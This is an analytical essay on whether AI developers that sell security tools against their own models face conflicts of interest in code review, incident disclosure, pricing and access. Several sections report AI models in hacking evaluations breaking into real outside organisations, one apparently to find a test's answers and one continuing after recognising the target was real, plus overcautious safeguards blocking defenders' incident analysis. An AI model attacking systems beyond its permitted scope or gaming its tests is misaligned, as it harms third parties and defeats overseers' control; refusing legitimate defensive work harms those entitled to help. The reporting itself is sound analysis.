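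Unlike the seller in the worked example, these firms are not fully independent of the developer. The developer earns money whenever a partner runs its model, so it still profits somewhat from leaving harm in place even when it doesn't sell the defense itself. Its share is probably smaller, because the partner takes a cut. The partner also brings things the developer lacks, such as knowledge of the customer's systems and a customer relationship it wants to keep.

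Partners can also protect buyers if they are free to switch models. Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that Palo Alto Networks had launched a service that uses both leading commercial models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. A security firm that can replace one developer's model with another's has less reason to repeat that developer's warnings, and more bargaining power over price, than a firm that has built its main product around a single model.

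Google and Microsoft sell both AI models and security products, and Bomey and Sabin note that each has introduced a cyber-focused model. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, they also make much of the software that attackers target. If Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and browser, some were in Microsoft's Windows and Google's Chrome. Customers expect free fixes for software they have already bought, so the two companies have a strong reason to find flaws in their own products whether or not they sell security. Microsoft has said it expects to keep releasing more fixes for some time.

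But the older software companies have a conflict of interest too, since a company that sells both an operating system and the tools to protect it could reserve its best protection for the tools. The roles also overlap at Microsoft, which makes software that needs defending, has its own cyber-focused model, and is one of the security companies that build Claude into their tools.

### When one company writes the code and reviews it

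The developers also sell tools that write new software. Anthropic has Claude Code for writing it and Claude Security for checking it, and OpenAI has Codex and Codex Security. DoorDash, the delivery company, praised Claude Security for helping it "generate and secure new code".

Anthropic has integrated its Claude Security scanner with its coding tool, Claude Code. A button next to each finding opens a Claude Code session to repair the flaw. Claude Security marks the flaw as fixed once the repair is in place and reopens the case if the problem returns. Claude Code may therefore write a flaw and later repair it, with Claude Security finding the flaw and confirming the repair. A developer that charges by usage can earn money at each stage.

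A developer that sells both a coding tool and security scans can build its best security checks into the coding tool, so that fewer flaws appear in the first place, or keep them for a separate product that finds the flaws later. It earns more from the second choice if customers don't notice the difference. This is a more realistic worry than Anthropic making Claude Code worse to sell more scans. That would be foolish, because coding tools have so far brought in far more money than security, and customers who found their new code full of security flaws could move to a competitor.

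There are signs that developers are also working on prevention. Anthropic says that many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to check software before release, and it expects such models to help produce software with far fewer security flaws. The flaws that made Mythos famous also had nothing to do with AI coding tools, since people wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in the 1990s. Anthropic's count of a million flaws combines old and new code, so it can't be used to tell how common AI-written flaws are. A customer could find out by labeling the code a model wrote and comparing its flaws with those in the rest.

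A more technical concern is that a model may miss its own mistakes. If it wrote insecure code because it failed to detect the danger, it may fail again when it reviews the code. As an invented example, suppose a coding model leaves 100 flaws in a large program. Half are slips, which a second look usually catches, and half are blind spots, which come from gaps in the model's knowledge of what is unsafe. A reviewer from the same family of models catches 95% of the slips but only 40% of the blind spots. A reviewer from another company has different weaknesses and catches 80% of both.

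| Review | Slips left | Blind spots left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Same family, once | 2.5 | 30 | 32.5 |
| Same family, twice | 0.1 | 18 | 18.1 |
| Different family, once | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Same family, then different | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

Both reviewers catch a fair share of the flaws, but a second review helps much more when it comes from another company. The table's figure for the repeated review is also optimistic, because it assumes that the model catches 40% of the remaining blind spots on its second attempt. A model that missed a flaw once is likely to miss it again, which would leave closer to 30 flaws.

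An independent reviewer can still be the worse choice, though. If the other company's reviewer caught only 60% of the flaws, it would leave 40 when used alone, compared with 32.5 for the same-family reviewer. A developer may also know its own model's common mistakes and train the reviewer to look for them, which would shrink the blind spots. It could also use the reviewer's findings to train the coding tool, which would be the best outcome for customers and would gradually reduce the need for the reviewer. How these effects balance depends on how many of a model's mistakes are blind spots. Customers can test this by planting known flaws and running more than one company's scanner.

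Customers can use Claude Security alongside other suppliers' products. It recognizes repairs made with other tools, and customers can connect it to their existing systems. But its repair button leads to Claude Code, and busy teams tend to choose the option that needs no setup.

### Marketing, and the argument that others will catch up

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that some analysts dismissed the restricted release as a way to generate excitement. The announcement certainly affected demand. Dotan and colleagues cite a report in The Information that news about Mythos had set off a rush to shift security budgets from older software to AI tools. This doesn't show that Anthropic intended to profit from the rush, and the company gave up revenue by keeping its strongest model off the open market.

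The AI security firm AISLE made a more specific criticism. Its researchers found that openly available models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented, including some that were decades old. But they had given the models short sections of code that they already knew contained the flaws. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another AI security firm, told Nolan that the hard part was finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and proving that an attacker could use it. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thought that smaller models might match Mythos when used by skilled people, but would need careful instructions and better tools.

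AISLE's result weakens the case for paying Anthropic more than the case for worrying about attacks. If free models can do much of the same work, attackers can use them too, and keeping Mythos from the public protects less than it seems to. Defenders could also get much of the benefit without buying from the developer, if they had the skill to break their code into manageable pieces and check the results. The hospitals and small utilities that the developers say they want to help usually lack that skill, so the finished product is worth more to them than the model alone.

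Developers answer the broader complaint that they sell protection against a problem they created by pointing to their competitors. In June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without protections against misuse. Nolan reported in April that OpenAI was already preparing a model that might match Mythos. OpenAI makes the same argument when it describes a short "window" for defenders to repair their systems before attackers catch up. A critical flaw in the programming language PHP suggests how quickly separate teams can reach the same result. OpenAI said that a researcher had found the flaw using its GPT-5.6 Sol model and that the security firm Wiz had found it separately, EconoTimes reported.

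This is a good reason to supply defenses, since attackers can use any company's models. It is a weaker justification for building the models, because each leading developer is one of the competitors that the others point to. If OpenAI and Anthropic each build a dangerous model because they expect the other to, each company's prediction helps make the other's come true.

Dotan and colleagues wrote that customers may have little choice but to buy from "the people who caused the problem", however they feel about it. That dependence troubled even people who did not object to the technology. Some open-source developers argued that Anthropic should release Mythos so that all defenders could use it, though attackers would have gained access too. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, was less concerned with whether Anthropic had made the right choice than with how much depended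 on a few private companies that don't answer to the public.

Anthropic has partly accepted the point. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could choose which organizations get early access and decide which flaws are serious enough to need urgent repair, but Claude Security would remain a commercial product.

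## Whether the arrangement distorts disclosure

A developer that sells defenses can gain by overstating how dangerous AI models are and, like any company, by understating its own failures. Both incentives can shape the announcement when a developer's model breaks into someone else's computers. The developer can cite the attack as proof of the threat, but it also has to admit that it lost control of its own product. A self-serving account would emphasize the model's skill and say little about the loss of control.

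Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview are the best test of overstatement, because outsiders have since checked many of them. The best evidence on understatement is what developers disclosed, and when, after their models attacked real companies in 2026.

### Counting the flaws

When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, people had checked only a small fraction of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that professional reviewers had examined 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic's estimate of the total assumed that the remaining reports would prove equally accurate. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, noted that the company had not said how many of the thousands it had validated.

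Carlini and colleagues admitted that they could not be certain how severe the flaws were and that some of their claims were hard to verify. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Instead, for some of the confidential reports, they published a hash, which is a short code computed from the report's text. Nobody can reconstruct a report from its hash. Anthropic promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw, and anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it said it did, but not that the flaw was serious.

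The April estimate was too high. In the May results, reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of the high and critical ratings they checked. About 5,500 of the 6,202 open-source flaws rated high or critical would deserve those ratings at April's rate, and about 3,900 at May's. The comparison is rough because the April figure measured exact agreement on a small sample. Still, "thousands" was correct at either rate, and Anthropic itself published the less flattering one.

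The disclosure dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives fuller numbers for all its models, at all levels of severity, as of November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

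The 94% of reviewed findings that the firms judged valid is less impressive than it looks because it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check. The company calls the number of repairs a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers had repaired about 12% of what it reported.

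In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thought it "fishy" that so few flaws had been fixed. He called the project a fantastic public relations move, rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. The maintainers' backlog is an innocent explanation for the few repairs. Secrecy is also normal at this stage, because under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in software security, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker before the public. But Schneier is right that a buyer deciding in April or May had to take most of the flaw count on trust.

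### What maintainers found

Maintainers are good judges of these claims because they know their own code and have nothing to sell. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, described how someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan 178,000 lines of code in curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The scan produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behavior already described in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

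Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He had seen no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools. Those tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that this comparison puts Mythos at a disadvantage, because the earlier tools had already caught the easier bugs and curl is only one project. He also praised the report's descriptions of about 20 other bugs, hardly any of which were false alarms.

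Stenberg criticized Anthropic's claims for one model, but he was emphatic that AI tools in general find far more flaws than older scanners. Curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, and they were more detailed and accurate than ever. He was spending almost all his working days on them.

Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects later produced a similar result on a larger scale. On November 5 the company emailed curl's maintainers to report 45 security vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers classed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 as ordinary bugs, and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was also wrong, and following its advice would have created the weakness it warned about.

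Of the 45 reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a security problem. Either number could appear in an honest summary, but they would give readers very different ideas of the danger. Anthropic's scanner exaggerated the danger by labeling ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, though it rated 44 of the reports as low severity. Some of the gap between the two percentages also arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

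Testing on Firefox had the opposite result. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A project that has already used several AI scanners will probably gain less from Mythos than one that hasn't, so neither curl nor Firefox is a good guide to what an ordinary customer would find.

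### What government testers measured

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could carry out attacks, a different skill from finding flaws in code. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed an attack on a second network, which the original had failed to do.

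The institute tested Mythos Preview on networks that nobody was defending, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. But its results support Anthropic's concern about the model's ability to carry out attacks.

Much of the disagreement about Mythos disappears when finding flaws is distinguished from exploiting them. Stenberg and Schneier doubted that it was much better at finding flaws, while Anthropic's largest measured gain was in exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The warning about attacks therefore has better support than the suggestion that defenders need this particular model to find their flaws, which is the claim that sells Claude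 Security.

OpenAI's warnings about its own model have held up even better. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its risk framework. A model is Critical if it can build working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* reports that the company later confirmed the rating.

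A government test result published on December 1 supports the rating. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had stronger security than the one Mythos Preview beat in April, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

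Thesis9 also lists reasons for caution. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A simulation without defenders is also not quite the "hardened real-world" system in OpenAI's definition. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, used real software and hardware for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that Astra's success rate on its hard challenges had risen from 17% to 39%, but that neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any in its top category.

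Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience. So a buyer who distrusts OpenAI's motives can get much the same warning from a government agency that does not sell a scanner.

### When models attacked outside companies

The record on developers' own failures is less reassuring. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company noticed suspicious activity three days later.

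OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six runs in which its models broke into the systems of three organizations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests, the test machines had internet access, though Anthropic had told the models otherwise. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

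| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests run by Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Attack took place | July 11–13 | April at the earliest |
| Developer noticed | July 19 | July 24 |
| Developer told those affected | July 20 | July 27 (one of the three had not replied by July 30) |
| Developer told the public | July 21 | July 30 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both went public within a week of finding the attacks, which is fast for a security incident, but they were slow to find them. Anthropic missed its earliest case for about three months, and neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed either. The attacks might still be unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed them.

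OpenAI had also missed earlier signs of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before June 27. That day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided to let the test continue. The public learned of this on August 26, five weeks after the first announcement, which had said only that OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally.

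The delay need not mean that OpenAI was hiding anything. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the earlier activity. Investigators often need weeks to piece events together, and Hugging Face's account changed too. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends Hugging Face's brief first notice as appropriately cautious and attributes the later changes to new evidence. OpenAI also published the embarrassing details itself, in a long report.

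The wording of the July announcement is better evidence of a conflict of interest. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and said it involved state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. It also encouraged other defenders to apply for access to its models and start experimenting with them. Readers learned how capable the models were and how to get them before they learned that the company had missed an alert. The advice may still have been good, since Hugging Face accepted the same access and its chief executive praised the collaboration.

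Anthropic's post reads less like an advertisement. Anthropic said that its models had used only basic techniques, which would not impress customers, and that Claude Opus 4.7 had kept attacking one company after recognizing that the target was real. Opus 4.7 first powered Claude Security, although Anthropic says the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the attacks. The post still protected the company's image by listing how Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly to Anthropic's advantage. For example, Anthropic's newest model stopped once it understood that the target was real, though the company cautioned against concluding much from three cases.

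Ordinary business motives are enough to explain both companies' behavior. Any business has reason to present a failure favorably, and a developer without a security product would still have worried about lawsuits and regulators. Selling defenses gives a developer another reason to publicize its models' abilities, which may lead it to disclose more than it otherwise would. But the extra disclosure may cover only what the models can do, and not how the company failed to control them.

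### Dozens of cases, or tens of thousands

On August 4 the AI Security Institute said it had documented more cases, 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that all these attempts failed and that the institute found no resulting harm. It adds that Irregular also ran the test environments in a case at Meta and in a separate one involving OpenAI's models. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are all clients of Irregular.

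By September, developers and testers had publicly described dozens of cases at most. Mills (2026) then reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Parekh (2026) quotes the Axios article as calling the problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known", and notes that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models for the second time since July.

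This gap does not prove that the developers concealed thousands of attacks, because an "incident" could be a model trying a forbidden command and failing, which happens often and harms nobody. Anthropic's July review found a successful attack on an outside organization in only about one run in 23,500. But if there were 30,000 incidents and even one in a thousand reached an outside company, the public would not know about 30 cases like the ones that made headlines in July.

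Without a breakdown of incidents, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is disclosing them selectively. In its July post, Anthropic gave both the number of runs it had searched and the number of attacks it found, so readers could judge how rare the attacks were. Developers could publish both numbers regularly, with the incidents sorted by how much harm they did, and reveal little that could help an attacker. This would also make it harder for a developer to publicize the incidents that make its models look powerful and leave out those that only embarrass it.

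### Who hears about a danger first

A developer can also distort disclosure without saying anything false, by choosing who hears about a danger first. The economists Karthik Kannan and Rahul Telang studied this problem in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (2005). At the time, the main body handling reports of software flaws was CERT, a publicly funded center that took reports from volunteers and then warned everyone. Firms such as iDefense had begun to pay people for reports and share them with their own subscribers.

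Kannan and Telang found that an unregulated, profit-seeking broker who pays for reports of flaws almost always leaves society worse off than a body like CERT. Payment does get more people to look for flaws, and they may find them before criminals do. But in the model, only the broker's subscribers can use the information to protect themselves, so a subscription is worth more when outsiders are in greater danger. This gives the broker a reason to let the information leak.

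A developer that sells protection against its own model can profit from a leak. Suppose each company without a subscription has a 10% chance of losing $1 million to an attack, and subscribers are safe. A subscription is then worth up to $100,000. If a leak raises the chance of an attack to 30%, the subscription is worth up to $300,000, and each company without one can expect to lose $200,000 more than before.

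The result depends on the broker leaking information. Kannan and Telang found that society does better when the broker can't leak or chooses not to, and that a regulated broker then outperforms CERT under some conditions. They also proposed a publicly funded body that pays for reports, which in their model always does better than a market-based broker. In practice, a broker caught leaking would also risk lawsuits and lost customers.

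AI developers are in a different position from Kannan and Telang's broker. Anthropic gives its findings to the maintainers who can fix them, at no charge and on a published schedule, and nobody has accused it of leaking them. But a developer can legitimately change how much danger outsiders face by choosing when to release its next model. It also decides who gets early access to defend themselves, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. A company without early access has more reason to buy protection on release day. Delaying the release until most organizations have repaired their systems would help those companies but reduce demand for that protection.

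The same choice arises with weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found using AI. In early December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

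There is a good case for restricting the findings. A software maker can often repair a flaw within weeks, but replacing an encryption method across the world's computers can take years, and criminals could use a published attack throughout that time. But secrecy means the public has to accept the companies' word that there is no immediate threat. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and a weakness that few people know about is useful to it.

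The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agreed that disclosure should be careful but opposed slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, long secrecy protects people only until somebody else finds the same weakness, and it leaves them less time to prepare. Her argument supports early disclosure to the people who can design replacements, whether or not they are customers or partners of the company that made the discovery.

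### A warning that a judge did not believe

In the worst case, a seller invents the danger. A former employee accused Tiversa of doing this. The company searched file-sharing networks for leaked documents and sold help in dealing with them. In 2008 it found a file from LabMD, a small medical laboratory, containing personal information about some 9,300 patients. Tiversa offered LabMD its services, and LabMD refused. Tiversa later gave information about the leak to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which brought a case against LabMD in 2013.

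Tiversa had claimed that the file had spread to several other computers, some of them linked to identity thieves. Richard Wallace, the former employee, testified that he had falsified the evidence on instructions from Tiversa's chief executive, Robert Boback. Boback denied it. In an initial decision in November 2015, the FTC's chief administrative law judge, D. Michael Chappell, found that Wallace was credible and Boback was not. He also found that Tiversa had reported LabMD in retaliation for its refusal to buy. He dismissed the case because the FTC's lawyers had not proved that LabMD's security practices were likely to cause consumers substantial harm.

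The agency's commissioners overruled him in 2016, ruling that exposing medical records was itself a harm. A federal appeals court threw out their order in 2018 because it was too vague to enforce. Neither decision restored Tiversa's claim that the file had spread.

The leak was real, and LabMD needed to know about it. But the judge rejected the claim that strangers already had the file, which made the leak sound urgent and which only Tiversa could check. Nobody has produced comparable evidence against an AI developer, though developers also make claims that only they can check, such as how many flaws they are holding back or how close a rival is to matching their model. If such a claim is exaggerated, presenting it with a true warning can make it more believable.

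### Telling a warning from an advertisement

Readers can distinguish an honest warning from marketing only by looking at behavior that would differ between honest and self-serving developers. An alarming tone does not distinguish them, and neither does selling a defense, since a developer that sincerely believed in the danger would also want to sell one.

Anthropic's hashes will be a better test as the company releases the reports behind them. Its ledger had more than 7,000 entries in November and shows any that Anthropic withdraws. The early claims were sound if maintainers mostly agree with the severity ratings as reports come out, but inflated if maintainers downgrade most of them, as curl's did, even if Anthropic believed the ratings at the time. The dashboard already lists Claude's rating separately from those of the outside firms and the maintainers, so anyone can compare them.

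Warnings that cost the developer money also deserve more weight. OpenAI gave up revenue, at least temporarily, when it slowed Astra's release, while the open letter about AI-enabled attacks cost its signatories little. Cost is an imperfect guide because a delay can also make customers more eager for the model, so a long delay is more convincing than a short one.

How a developer treats bad news about its own products is harder to fake. A developer that reports a failed scan or a missed alert as promptly as a newly discovered threat is probably not choosing its disclosures to sell something. Selective disclosure would be more likely if a series of failures became public only because a victim, a reporter or an outside tester found them first.

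Finally, some warnings include checkable predictions. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI has already produced a model that beat a harder test than the one Mythos Preview beat in April, but one company doesn't confirm the prediction. In September OpenAI predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. Insurers and government agencies count attacks for their own purposes, and their figures for 2027 should show whether OpenAI was right.

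## Pricing and access

Developers that supply both a model and defenses against it could exploit customers by charging extra for protection that should come with the model, setting a high price for the defenses because buyers have no alternative, or giving the defenses away until customers depend on them. Price alone is rarely enough to identify these practices, because a high price may reflect high costs and a free trial may be generous.

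### What the developers charge

AI developers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually shorter than a word. Anthropic's price for its strongest security model has fallen quickly. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote, according to Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*. Anthropic cut this to $10 and $50 for Mythos 5 in June, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for the version released in November.

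That is a fall of 68% in seven months. A company whose customers had no alternative would have had little reason to cut its price so fast, though Anthropic's costs may have fallen too. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower price per task. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. CloudZero cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, cost about twice as much per task as its predecessor, despite its lower token price.

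OpenAI charges more for a model that refuses less. In September, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20 and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built on Sol, at $12.50 and $75. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, which shows that a developer can let defenders past some safeguards without charging extra. OpenAI's higher price could be innocent, since it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber further for security work, has fewer customers to share the cost, and was selling Sol at a promotional price. But outsiders don't know what either model costs to run, so they can't tell how much of the difference is profit.

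Forrester criticized Daybreak on other grounds, arguing that OpenAI was raising expectations of what security should include and charging customers by the token to keep up. At the time, OpenAI had not published a price for its specialized security model, and customers had to contact its sales staff. The price list has since fixed part of that problem. The largest contracts, which SemiAnalysis values at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, are still private, so outsiders can neither show nor rule out that their prices are distorted.

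### What a scan might cost

Claude Security has no platform fee. Anthropic charges only for the tokens used, according to its *Use Claude Security*, though customers also need a Claude Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security* explains that costs rise with the size and number of scans but gives no price for a typical one. Arnica, which offers a calculator for these costs, complains that across the whole market, token prices are public but buyers can't see how many tokens a scan will use.

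Suppose a small water utility has 200,000 lines of its own code and a large bank has 100 million, with 10 tokens per line. Suppose also that the model reads the equivalent of all the code five times as it traces data and rechecks its findings, and writes one token for every ten it reads. It would then read 10 million tokens and write 1 million for the utility, and 500 times as many of each for the bank.

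| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Small utility | Large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September price) | $4 / $20 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $120 | $60,000 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (September price) | $12.50 / $75 | $200 | $100,000 |

If the model read the code 50 times instead of five and wrote ten times as much, the Mythos scan would cost the utility $1,200 and the bank $600,000. The number of tokens can therefore affect the cost more than the choice of supplier does. A cautious customer can scan a small part of its code first and set a spending limit, which Claude Security allows.

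Even at $1,200, the scan is unlikely to be the utility's biggest expense. If it reports 20 possible flaws and an engineer paid $80 an hour spends three hours on each, checking them costs $4,800. The utility may also be unable to scan the software it most needs to protect. Anthropic's terms limit Claude Security to code that the customer owns and has the rights to scan, and they exclude code licensed from other companies. A small utility probably buys most of the software that runs its pumps, so it would have to ask the supplier to run the scan.

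Small buyers pay the same listed price per token as a bank and may qualify for discounts, so these prices don't suggest that the developers are overcharging them. OpenAI offers federal, state, local and tribal governments half off Daybreak Blue, the tier that uses its ordinary models (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). A city-owned utility would probably qualify and could then run the $60 scan for $30.

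### Free use and what follows it

OpenAI's $1 billion is credit for its own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Anthropic likewise gives its Glasswing partners credits for its own products, and in August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits.

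Anthropic also offers its business customers up to $25,000 of free Claude Security use a month for two months, ending on December 31, 2026. The utility in the example would pay nothing for its scan, and the bank could cover up to $50,000 of a $60,000 scan by spreading it over both months. The credits apply automatically, and customers are charged automatically once the credits run out. When Anthropic replaced an earlier version of the product in November, most projects with regular scans switched automatically to continuous monitoring within a day or two. Customers can pause the scans and see their daily cost, but they have to check it themselves.

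Free security tools can lead to lasting dependence, as happened with Microsoft and the US government. In 2021, after hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from US agencies, the company pledged $150 million in technical services to improve the government's security. ProPublica reported that Microsoft also gave agencies its advanced security tools free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them. The tools were part of the G5 license, which Microsoft had struggled for years to sell to the government. It cost nearly 60% more than the G3 license that many federal employees used. After the trial ended, the Defense Department and many civilian agencies began paying for the G5.

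Former sales staff told ProPublica that this was the plan, because they knew agencies were unlikely to remove the tools after the work of installing them. Microsoft replied that its sole goal was to meet an urgent request from the administration, that renewal was not guaranteed, and that agencies could use other suppliers. Both accounts can be true, since the agencies quickly got better protection but would then find it expensive to leave Microsoft.

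The cost of switching limits how much a supplier can raise its price. Suppose a rival charges a utility $10,000 a year, and switching to the rival would cost a one-time $15,000. If the utility plans three years ahead, its current supplier can charge up to $15,000 a year before switching saves money. A utility that accepted a free first year could then pay $45,000 over four years, compared with $40,000 if it had chosen the rival from the start. It would still be better off if the later price stayed below about $13,300 a year, or if an attack came during the months it would have spent waiting for the rival's product.

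Customers should find it easier to leave an AI scanner than an office system that every employee uses. The repairs they have already made stay in place, and they can export Claude Security's findings to other tools. But a team that has spent months correcting its threat model may not want to rebuild it for another scanner.

OpenAI's government discount lasts until the end of 2028, which protects agencies for longer than a one-year trial would. But the discount is a percentage off the standard price, and OpenAI can change that price. In a later article, ProPublica applied the lesson from Microsoft to AI. It noted that OpenAI had offered agencies ChatGPT for $1 and Google had offered them Gemini for 47 cents, and it urged agencies to consider what they would pay later. It is too early to tell whether the price of AI security will rise once customers depend on it.

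### Access as a second price

A customer who is willing to pay may still be refused access. In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team was investigating the attack by OpenAI's models and wanted AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which included real attack commands. The team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker.

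Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model on its own computers also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the log from leaving its systems. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' tendency to refuse for the test in which they attacked Hugging Face, but it brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program only after the breach.

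Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told her that defenders should not have to ask anyone's permission during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest too. His company was more moderate in its disclosure, saying that the episode was not an argument against safeguards and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

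Restricting a dangerous ability also restricts defense, because attackers and defenders need much of the same help. Suppose a developer receives 990 requests about attack code from defenders and 10 from attackers. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly stops 20% of the defenders will block nine attackers and 198 defenders, or 22 defenders for each attacker. That could still be worthwhile if one successful attack did more damage than 22 delays. But the delays harm the defenders, and the developer doesn't compensate them.

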